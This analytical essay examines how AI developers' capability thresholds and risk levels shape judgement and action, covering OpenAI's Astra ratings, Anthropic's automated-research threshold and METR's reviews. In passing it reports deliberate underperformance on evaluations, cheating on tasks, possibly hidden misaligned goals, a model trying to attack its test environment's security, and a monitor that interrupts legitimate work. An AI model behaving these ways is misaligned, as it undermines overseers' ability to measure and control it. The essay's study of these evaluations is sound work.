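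OpenAI's conclusion about the Critical threshold took a different route. That threshold concerns a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra passed none:

| Prediction test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells will package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
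| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations arise as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These thresholds are judgments, not expert scores. OpenAI set the last three partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them was difficult. For the first, it relied on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. A threshold of 0.60 is therefore an opinion about where danger might begin, even though it looks much like a threshold of 36.4%, which is a measurement of what scientists can do.

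### What a low score cannot rule out

Astra's failure on all four Critical tests supports a weaker conclusion than its success on the virology test. If a model solves a problem without having seen the answer, it can solve that kind of problem. If it fails, the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and it might still succeed with further training. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

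The refusal-adjusted score is an upper bound on what this version of Astra would have scored on this test, under the same conditions, without refusals. Because Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA was 45.37%, its refusals cannot explain why it fell short of 54%. The model might still reach 54% with better tools or more guidance. Readers can easily mistake the bound on the test score for a bound on the model's capability, particularly when they see the words "conservative upper bound" beside a low score.

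Before using a lower bound to rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator also has to consider that the model may have underperformed deliberately. Conversely, a model that has read the answers may score well without having the skill. OpenAI kept the questions in two of its High tests unpublished partly for that reason.

Saturation also makes test scores less informative. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI noted that the older GPT-5.5 had done better, and suggested that the test might be saturated and the difference due to chance. In September, Astra scored 48.44% before adjustment.

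A test can apparently stop improving at around half marks. OpenAI does not explain why, but some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous, or impossible to answer without seeing the experiment. Chance also matters on a test of this length. If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.48 and *n* = 156, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a half-point difference between two models is no evidence that one is better.

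A saturated test can still show that a model outperforms experts, but not how far its ability has grown since it surpassed them, or whether the next model is more dangerous. Expert thresholds are therefore much less useful than they were. Luca Righetti, who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance, describes the change in a post for METR (2026). Companies used to give models biology tests on which AI did worse than experts, and could treat the low scores as evidence against a serious danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Most such tests can no longer provide reassurance, and a high score alone does not prove that a novice would benefit from the model's help.

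### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Very few public studies have put novices in a laboratory and measured what they achieve with AI. The largest is the trial that Righetti worked on, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It had 153 participants with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the programs that normally block dangerous answers turned off.

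The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
2. keeping human cells alive
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells
5. measuring RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information

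Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, so they had to choose from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

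The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

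Hong and colleagues then divided the later four tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made no difference or slightly lowered the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely.

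The choice of measure matters here as much as it does in OpenAI's assessment. Completion of the central tasks shows no benefit from AI, but results on the smaller steps suggest that it helped people start and get further. A policymaker who remembers only "no significant difference" would miss that progress. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary by Active Site, the group that ran the trial, reports both findings.

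Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show how an experienced person handles a flask, which is difficult to convey in writing. Over the study, people in the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while those in the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could analyse images. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

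Novices gained far more from AI when the tasks involved no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. The trials used different people and tasks, so a direct comparison is risky, but the difference in results is still a reason not to infer success at the bench from success on a written test.

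### What the trial could have missed

The laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than real weapon-making in some respects. Participants did not have to find suppliers, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into a single project. Some could not start virus production because they had not yet succeeded at cell culture, so the results for each task are hard to interpret.

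When the trial began, the best available models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. All three are more than a year older than Astra, and newer models have surpassed them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do. Participants may also have become better at using AI since the trial.

A later study changed the likely explanation for the weak result. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing pieces and a method for joining them, a step that requires no manual skill.

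The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Twelve of them succeeded, about 21%, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many had requested other pieces as well. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and a workable method, which puts the success rate for that group at 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, and some novices had followed it.

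This reduction mattered because the category "requested the correct materials" did not distinguish choosing the right pieces from asking for a large selection that happened to include them. Researchers who relied on it put too much weight on manual skill. The correction does not prove that better advice would have been enough, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

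The finding partly supports and partly challenges OpenAI's assessment. Written tests look more relevant than the original trial suggested, because bad advice was holding people back and a written test can measure the quality of advice. But OpenAI's hypothesis emphasises tacit knowledge, and many of these novices failed earlier, at a choice they could in principle have made on a computer.

Newer written tests come closer to that kind of choice but still differ from work at the bench. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan this sort of DNA work and checks the plans in a simulated laboratory. The paper states that the test does not directly measure whether people get better results in a real one. The simulator reports only the first error that stops an experiment, so the results don't show whether the later steps would have worked.

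Direct measurement seems to influence expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and experienced forecasters gave much more similar estimates of biological risk after learning the trial's result. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not fully explain the change. Before the result, such forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the central tasks.

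Time is the main reason companies still rely on written tests. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of written biology tests. Righetti proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with written tests for the models released in between. Even on that schedule, evaluators would struggle to keep up with new releases. An eight-week trial that began on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have ended less than three weeks before the company released GPT-6.2.

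## How a cut-off affects judgement near it

In November 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of research tasks on which any score below 0.6 would rule out a dangerous ability. The model scored 0.604. At 0.596 it would have been about equally good at research, but staff could have ruled out the dangerous ability.

Cases near a cut-off are the best test of the perception claim, that people with the same evidence notice different things in different formats. Two models on either side of a cut-off can be almost equally capable. If readers see a large difference between them, their assigned levels are a more likely cause than the evidence.

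### Lines labelled A and B

In the classic experiment on this effect, Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, which ran from about 16 to 23 centimetres in steps of roughly 5%. For some participants, the four shorter lines were always labelled A and the four longer ones B. Others saw the same lines with no labels, or with labels assigned at random.

People who saw consistent labels exaggerated the difference between the A lines and the B lines. Random labels did not have this effect, so labels changed people's estimates only when they were related to length. There was weaker evidence that lines with the same label also came to look more alike as people got used to the labels.

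Later researchers had difficulty reproducing the result. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* reports a successful replication, in which Belgian and American participants estimated lengths in inches or centimetres. The labels more strongly affected people using the unfamiliar unit, which suggests that people rely more on categories when they are unsure. De Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust*, found that learned visual categories affected judgement on three tasks, including rating how similar two images were. But researchers can analyse such data in many ways and have rarely fixed their method in advance, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

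Unlike people estimating the length of a line, an evaluator who has the figure 0.604 on the page does not need to estimate it. But the evaluator could still exaggerate the difference when judging how much more dangerous a model at 0.604 is than one at 0.596. Few people have a sense of how much a hundredth of a point on that test matters, so most readers resemble the Belgians working in inches. Test staff who have read many transcripts may have a better sense of it and depend less on the label.

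Working in a group may not help. *Mind Melds* describes an experiment in which people who had briefly seen the nonsense words "talp" and "gek" as names for two categories sorted items into more sharply separated groups than people who had seen no labels. Their arrangements were also more alike, and the correlation between how sharply people divided the items and how far they agreed was above 0.9. Members of a safety committee who have all learned the same levels might agree for a similar reason, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that a rating is correct.

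### Two risks in the wrong order

Levels can also mislead readers who perceive everything correctly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the grids that many organisations use to sort risks by likelihood and severity. Each cell has a level, often shown as a colour. Cox found that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

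Suppose a company uses a four-cell risk matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and loss at £50 million. It rates a risk High if both values are above their cut-offs, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | £48 million | Low | £23.0 million |
| B | 55% | £5 million | Medium | £2.75 million |

The company would deal with B first, although A's expected loss is more than eight times as large. A is just below both cut-offs, and the matrix doesn't show how close it is.

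These mistakes can be systematic. Put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1, divide both at 0.5, and suppose that severe harms are rarer, so that the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk of severity *s* then has an expected loss of

*s*(0.75 − *s*).

Risks rated Low have a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, and this formula gives them an expected loss of at least 0.125. Risks rated Medium have a severity below 0.25 or above 0.5, and an expected loss below 0.125. Every Medium risk is therefore smaller than every Low one. A manager would rank the risks more accurately by tossing a coin, which is why Cox calls matrices used under such conditions "worse than useless". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* reworks another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

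Counting passes can produce the same kind of reversal, even though capability levels do not multiply likelihood by severity. OpenAI's indicative thresholds on its four High biology tests are 31%, 54%, 80% and 36.4%. A hypothetical model that scores 32%, 55%, 81% and 10% would pass three tests, while a stronger model that scores 90%, 53%, 79% and 90% would pass only two. OpenAI's reviewers could correct for this if they look at the scores.

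Training does not remove this problem for a reader who has only the level, because the level no longer contains the information needed to get the order right. This loss of information explains the problem without a theory of perception.

Experiments on colour come closer to the perception claim. In two randomised studies, people chose between ways of reducing risk or said how much they would pay for them. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how people understand risk, reports that those using coloured matrices favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

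That finding suggests that technical skill may not protect a safety committee from the effect of a cut-off. However, it does not fully apply to threshold reports, because crossing a boundary in one often has real consequences. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, so its reviewers have good reason to care more about a small change that crosses that threshold than about a larger one that does not.

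### Ruling out an automated researcher

The 0.6 cut-off belonged to Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Such a model could speed up AI development so much that Anthropic's risk management could no longer keep pace. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.5 (*System Card*, 2025) nor its successor, Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026), had crossed the threshold.

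| Evidence | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks (below 0.6 rules the ability out) | 0.604 | 0.6124 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of code | 252 times | 427 times with experimental tools, 190 times with standard ones |
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly very heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Median estimate of productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
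| Mean estimate of productivity gain | 220% | 152% |
| Staff reported as believing the model met the threshold | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out the ability, and said it would probably stop using them. It therefore based its decision on that model mainly on the survey.

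The two surveys are hard to compare. For Opus 4.5, most participants came from the 30 staff who used Anthropic's coding tool most, and they spent more than two hours assessing the model. Anthropic had also decided in advance that the survey would count towards ruling out the threshold if the median productivity gain was below threefold and fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher. Two people called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement, with serious caveats, but nobody thought it had crossed the threshold.

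For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, and set no rule in advance. It asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five who gave the higher answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the result as 0 of 16.

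Each step removed some of the disagreement. The original answers, split 11, 3 and 2, became 0 of 16, and then a determination that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. A careful reader can still recover most of the disagreement from the system card, where Anthropic gives the original answers and describes the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

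The cut-off doesn't seem to have distorted Anthropic's view in the way the labels distorted the lines, which would have led staff to treat 0.604 as very different from 0.596. Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4.5 had only just reached the cut-off, and then looked for other kinds of evidence. This followed from the test's design, since a score below 0.6 ruled the ability out while a higher one only called for closer scrutiny. Once staff could no longer rule the ability out by the score, they had to ask whether short, well-defined tasks measured a researcher's job at all.

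Crossing the threshold would have required two safeguards. Anthropic already had the security measures in place, and it chose to write the other, a detailed argument about the risk of misaligned behaviour, whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed. It had announced this policy with Opus 4.5 so that it could comply with its own rules "without making difficult calls about edge cases". This weakens the objection that Anthropic turned to softer evidence as soon as the tests stopped supporting the conclusion it wanted, though announcing that a model could replace its researchers might still have brought unwelcome attention from regulators.

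Anthropic generalised from such cases when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, writing that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests could no longer show whether the danger was low or high, and even a large laboratory trial had not answered the question.

In these cases, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The people choosing between two levels saw the uncertainty clearly because they had to defend their choice. Outsiders who learned only which safeguards were in force would have seen much less of it. A cut-off can therefore make evaluators notice uncertainty that it hides from readers of the result.

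Models did not move from the grey zone past the threshold as quickly as Anthropic had expected. In July 2026, under its rewritten policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

### What METR noticed

Anthropic's extra argument about Opus 4.6 was a sabotage risk report, which examined whether the model might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It had concluded the same about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in a pilot report the year before, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

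METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6, so someone who compared only the two verdicts would find no disagreement. But METR also judged 15 separate claims. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR also found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims, including the overall verdict.

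METR gave more weight than Anthropic to signs of bad conduct. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own software tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It thought Anthropic might have missed other behaviour of this kind. It also thought "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the survey result, and doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

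In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely and identified a cut-off in the questionnaire itself. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and a colleague who put it near zero had to tick the same box. Even 16 answers in that box could not have established that the chance was very low, which Anthropic needed to know.

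The questionnaire may also have made people more likely to choose that box. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, its opening line said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule that level in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought it plausible that this framing led staff to understate what the model could do. It raised a similar concern about the follow-up, because Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations but found no reason to suspect strong pressure. However, it learned that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

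This is the best example so far of a format affecting the evidence that evaluators receive. The problem is one of ordinary survey design, and METR proposed the usual remedies: a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage.

METR also objected to where the threshold was set. An AI system that ran every experiment while people still chose the direction of research could speed up progress enormously without fully automating anyone's job. Evaluators who focus on whether a model has crossed the threshold for full automation may pay too little attention to dangers that arise before then.

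METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests reassured it, as did months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

The two organisations' readings may differ for reasons other than Ihde's multistability. METR worked from a different body of evidence. It had its own measurements, saw unpublished material from Anthropic and, for the March review, received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had a different task. Anthropic had to decide how dangerous its model was, while METR had to decide whether the argument was sound, and a reviewer with that task will naturally find more gaps.

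Some of the disagreement was also temporary. Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones but kept its doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews, so METR was not a fully independent reader either. Testing multistability properly would require giving the same file to several reviewers who could not consult one another and checking whether their readings fell into a few distinct groups.

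In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model.

### Softer boundaries

Companies can make a single cut-off matter less by acting before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations include an alert threshold, which signals that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level, though the company judged that it had not reached the level itself. Google DeepMind responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold gave staff a way to label a model as close to the level and a reason to act, but it also created a second cut-off with its own borderline cases.

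Another method is to leave a gap between the score that rules an ability out and the score that rules it in. On two of Anthropic's biology tests, a score below 50% rules out the need for a certain level of protection, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between them means more evidence is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza test, which Anthropic described as at the upper threshold. That description had little practical effect, because the company was already applying the protections.

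The benefit of leaving a gap below the cut-off is easy to calculate when the error comes from chance. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a model whose true ability is one point above a cut-off on such a test has about a 40% chance of scoring below it. If staff ruled out an ability only when the score was at least eight points below the cut-off, they would miss a model whose true ability is exactly at the cut-off about 2% of the time, instead of half the time.

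The drawback of a statistical margin is that more models end up in the middle, where staff have to find slower and more expensive evidence. A margin also doesn't address Anthropic's main doubt, which was whether the test measures the dangerous ability at all. A model can score many standard errors above a cut-off on a test that has little to do with real research.

Evaluators could also publish a range, such as a 5% to 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had asked its 16 employees for percentages, readers could have seen whether those who answered "unlikely" meant 2% or 45%. Someone would still have to choose the probability at which safeguards become necessary, but the estimate would be separate from that choice, so readers could apply a different cut-off. However, a range can suggest more precision than the estimates justify, since METR doubts that staff can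 accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

### Without Low and Medium

In 2025 OpenAI removed Low and Medium from its scale, explaining that the two levels had played no practical part in running its framework. This is a reasonable simplification for a company that only needs to know when to add safeguards. It also removes a boundary at which readers might exaggerate small differences, and the label "Low", which might reassure them too much.

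Readers outside OpenAI can no longer see gradual increases in risk from its ratings alone. The company rated GPT-4o low for biological threats in August 2024, and a few months later rated its successor o1 medium for chemical and biological dangers. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Readers could see the danger rising before it reached the level that required stronger safeguards. On the present scale, GPT-4o and o1 would both be below High, and readers would have to compare test scores across reports to notice the difference.

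Cox's work gives another reason to keep a middle level. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix's ranking matches the underlying numbers. One of Cox's requirements for a sound matrix is that every risk at the top level should be larger than every risk at the bottom. If cells at those two levels share an edge, two almost identical risks on either side of it can receive opposite ratings. A middle level separates them, so an error at a boundary moves a risk by only one step. A capability scale with only one line between "no special safeguards" and "High" lacks this protection unless the company adds something like an alert threshold.

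Anthropic's Risk Reports still distinguish between low grades, though they grade overall risk and not capability alone. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change that a scale starting at High would not have shown. The company kept the risk from automated research at "low" but expressed less confidence in that judgement, because its best tests had stopped being informative. The grade alone did not show this drop in confidence.

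## How a reported level leads to action

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached that level, the first time it had rated a model Critical, and on 3 September it released the model. If a report's format steers what people do, as the action claim holds, the effect should be easiest to find in this case.

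The timing makes it harder to test whether the reported level led to action. OpenAI had connected its own models to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, so by August both the break-in and the reported level gave it reason to tighten security and slow down.

### From suspicion to release

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carry out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal. OpenAI based its first announcement about Astra on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. It says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion only the night before. The company introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's files, and paused any internal work on Astra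 that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety groups to test it.

Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence from public and private automated tests and from expert assessments. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

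OpenAI released Astra, but the reported level affected what customers received. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, other customers could use the model only for defensive tasks such as checking code for security faults. When OpenAI tested whether models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a monitor that could pause a task, and warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

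### Separating the level from the incident

OpenAI gave two slightly different accounts of why it had slowed down. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful work) on the latest models intended for release. On 1 September, the company linked the same pause only to the incident.

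| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The incident |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both (18 August), the incident (1 September) |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security controls | The level |
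| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The level |
| Restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity work at release | The level |

None of the three announcements gives dates for the two-week pause. If the pause began when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, it ended before 7 August. In the week of the first announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) places the conference before the announcement, so the slowdown had started before OpenAI made any level public. But staff may already have seen Astra's early results.

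Outside accounts also give the incident more weight. Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as a response to it, and a source told Axios that the incident had begun a wider change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company had some reason to prefer that account, since slowing down under its own rules looks better than reacting to an accident.

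OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is the best evidence that the level itself had an effect. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so the incident alone does not explain the extra monitoring.

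OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A serious alarm goes to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models with tools. Part of the level's effect may therefore have been to make the company start three months earlier than it would have anyway.

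The incident also influenced how OpenAI judged the safeguards the level required. The company reused the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the simulated tests, and Astra in none. This result helped OpenAI argue that a Critical model was safe to release.

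### What the written rule required

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It must also start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. When OpenAI responded on 7 August, it only suspected that Astra was Critical. It had decided more than a year earlier to act before it was certain, so the response can be explained without a special theory of instruments.

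The rule does not explain everything OpenAI did, because the company continued the Astra training and tests that met the stricter controls. The framework described a High standard for safeguards but left the Critical one for later, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before it had a Critical model. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until the company had written the missing standard. OpenAI's conduct fits a looser reading, in which the controls it announced in August were that standard, though on 7 August it could also have argued that Astra was not yet officially Critical.

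Verbeek's terms, invitation and inhibition, might help explain what people do when a rule leaves them this much choice. A rating of Critical might make isolation and restricted access seem natural to a manager, and an ordinary launch unthinkable. But the managers also had alarming test results, and a full halt would have been very expensive, which could explain a partial pause equally well. OpenAI also applied its strictest security to all other cyber-related research, whatever the model's rating, which suggests that staff were responding more to the danger than to the rating.

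The rating may have had more influence on people whom the rule does not bind. OpenAI voluntarily told the United States government that it would delay the release. An official who could not assess a list of software flaws could understand "critical" at once. To a company that wants to find its own flaws before attackers do, however, a Critical rating is close to a recommendation. Ihde would call this difference in meaning between readers multistability, although no one has published evidence that customers read the rating that way.

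Verbeek's ideas fit the safeguards better than the rating. OpenAI now has to test whether a model like Astra behaves as intended (an alignment evaluation) before staff can use it internally. OpenAI's monitors can also stop a task automatically. Like speed bumps, these measures affect even people who disagree with the framework or have never read it. The rating led to these safeguards only because people chose to build them.

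Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the rule with a related theory in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They asked which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and for whom. The term "invitation" does not distinguish these degrees of influence. They compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that it requests tests for some of the dangers in three of them and demands no tests. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make a decision without it.

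In this scheme, nobody can work around a demand, and Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is physically only a PDF file. By that standard, no document could demand anything of people willing to ignore it. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, because it removed the Medium level and requires no extra safeguards below High. "Allows" seems more accurate, since the absence of a barrier is not a reason to act. Their analysis identifies who could have overruled the rating, but it cannot predict whether they would. In August 2026, OpenAI's leaders accepted delays they had the authority to refuse.

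OpenAI soon proposed a rule that depends less on levels. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to make the case for safety in structured documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, even if the model had not crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had already loosened the connection between levels and pauses. Its policy of 24 February 2026 dropped the earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. For each threshold, the policy instead lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

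Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ considerably from its own plans. For models that could help expert teams make novel biological weapons, it recommends that developers protect a model's files even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean security close to Level 4 on RAND's security scale. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and apply them to more uses of its models.

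Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem, because the total danger from AI depends on what several developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

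The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which the company defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards.** It will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

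A capability level can therefore still lead to a pause, but only when combined with facts about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

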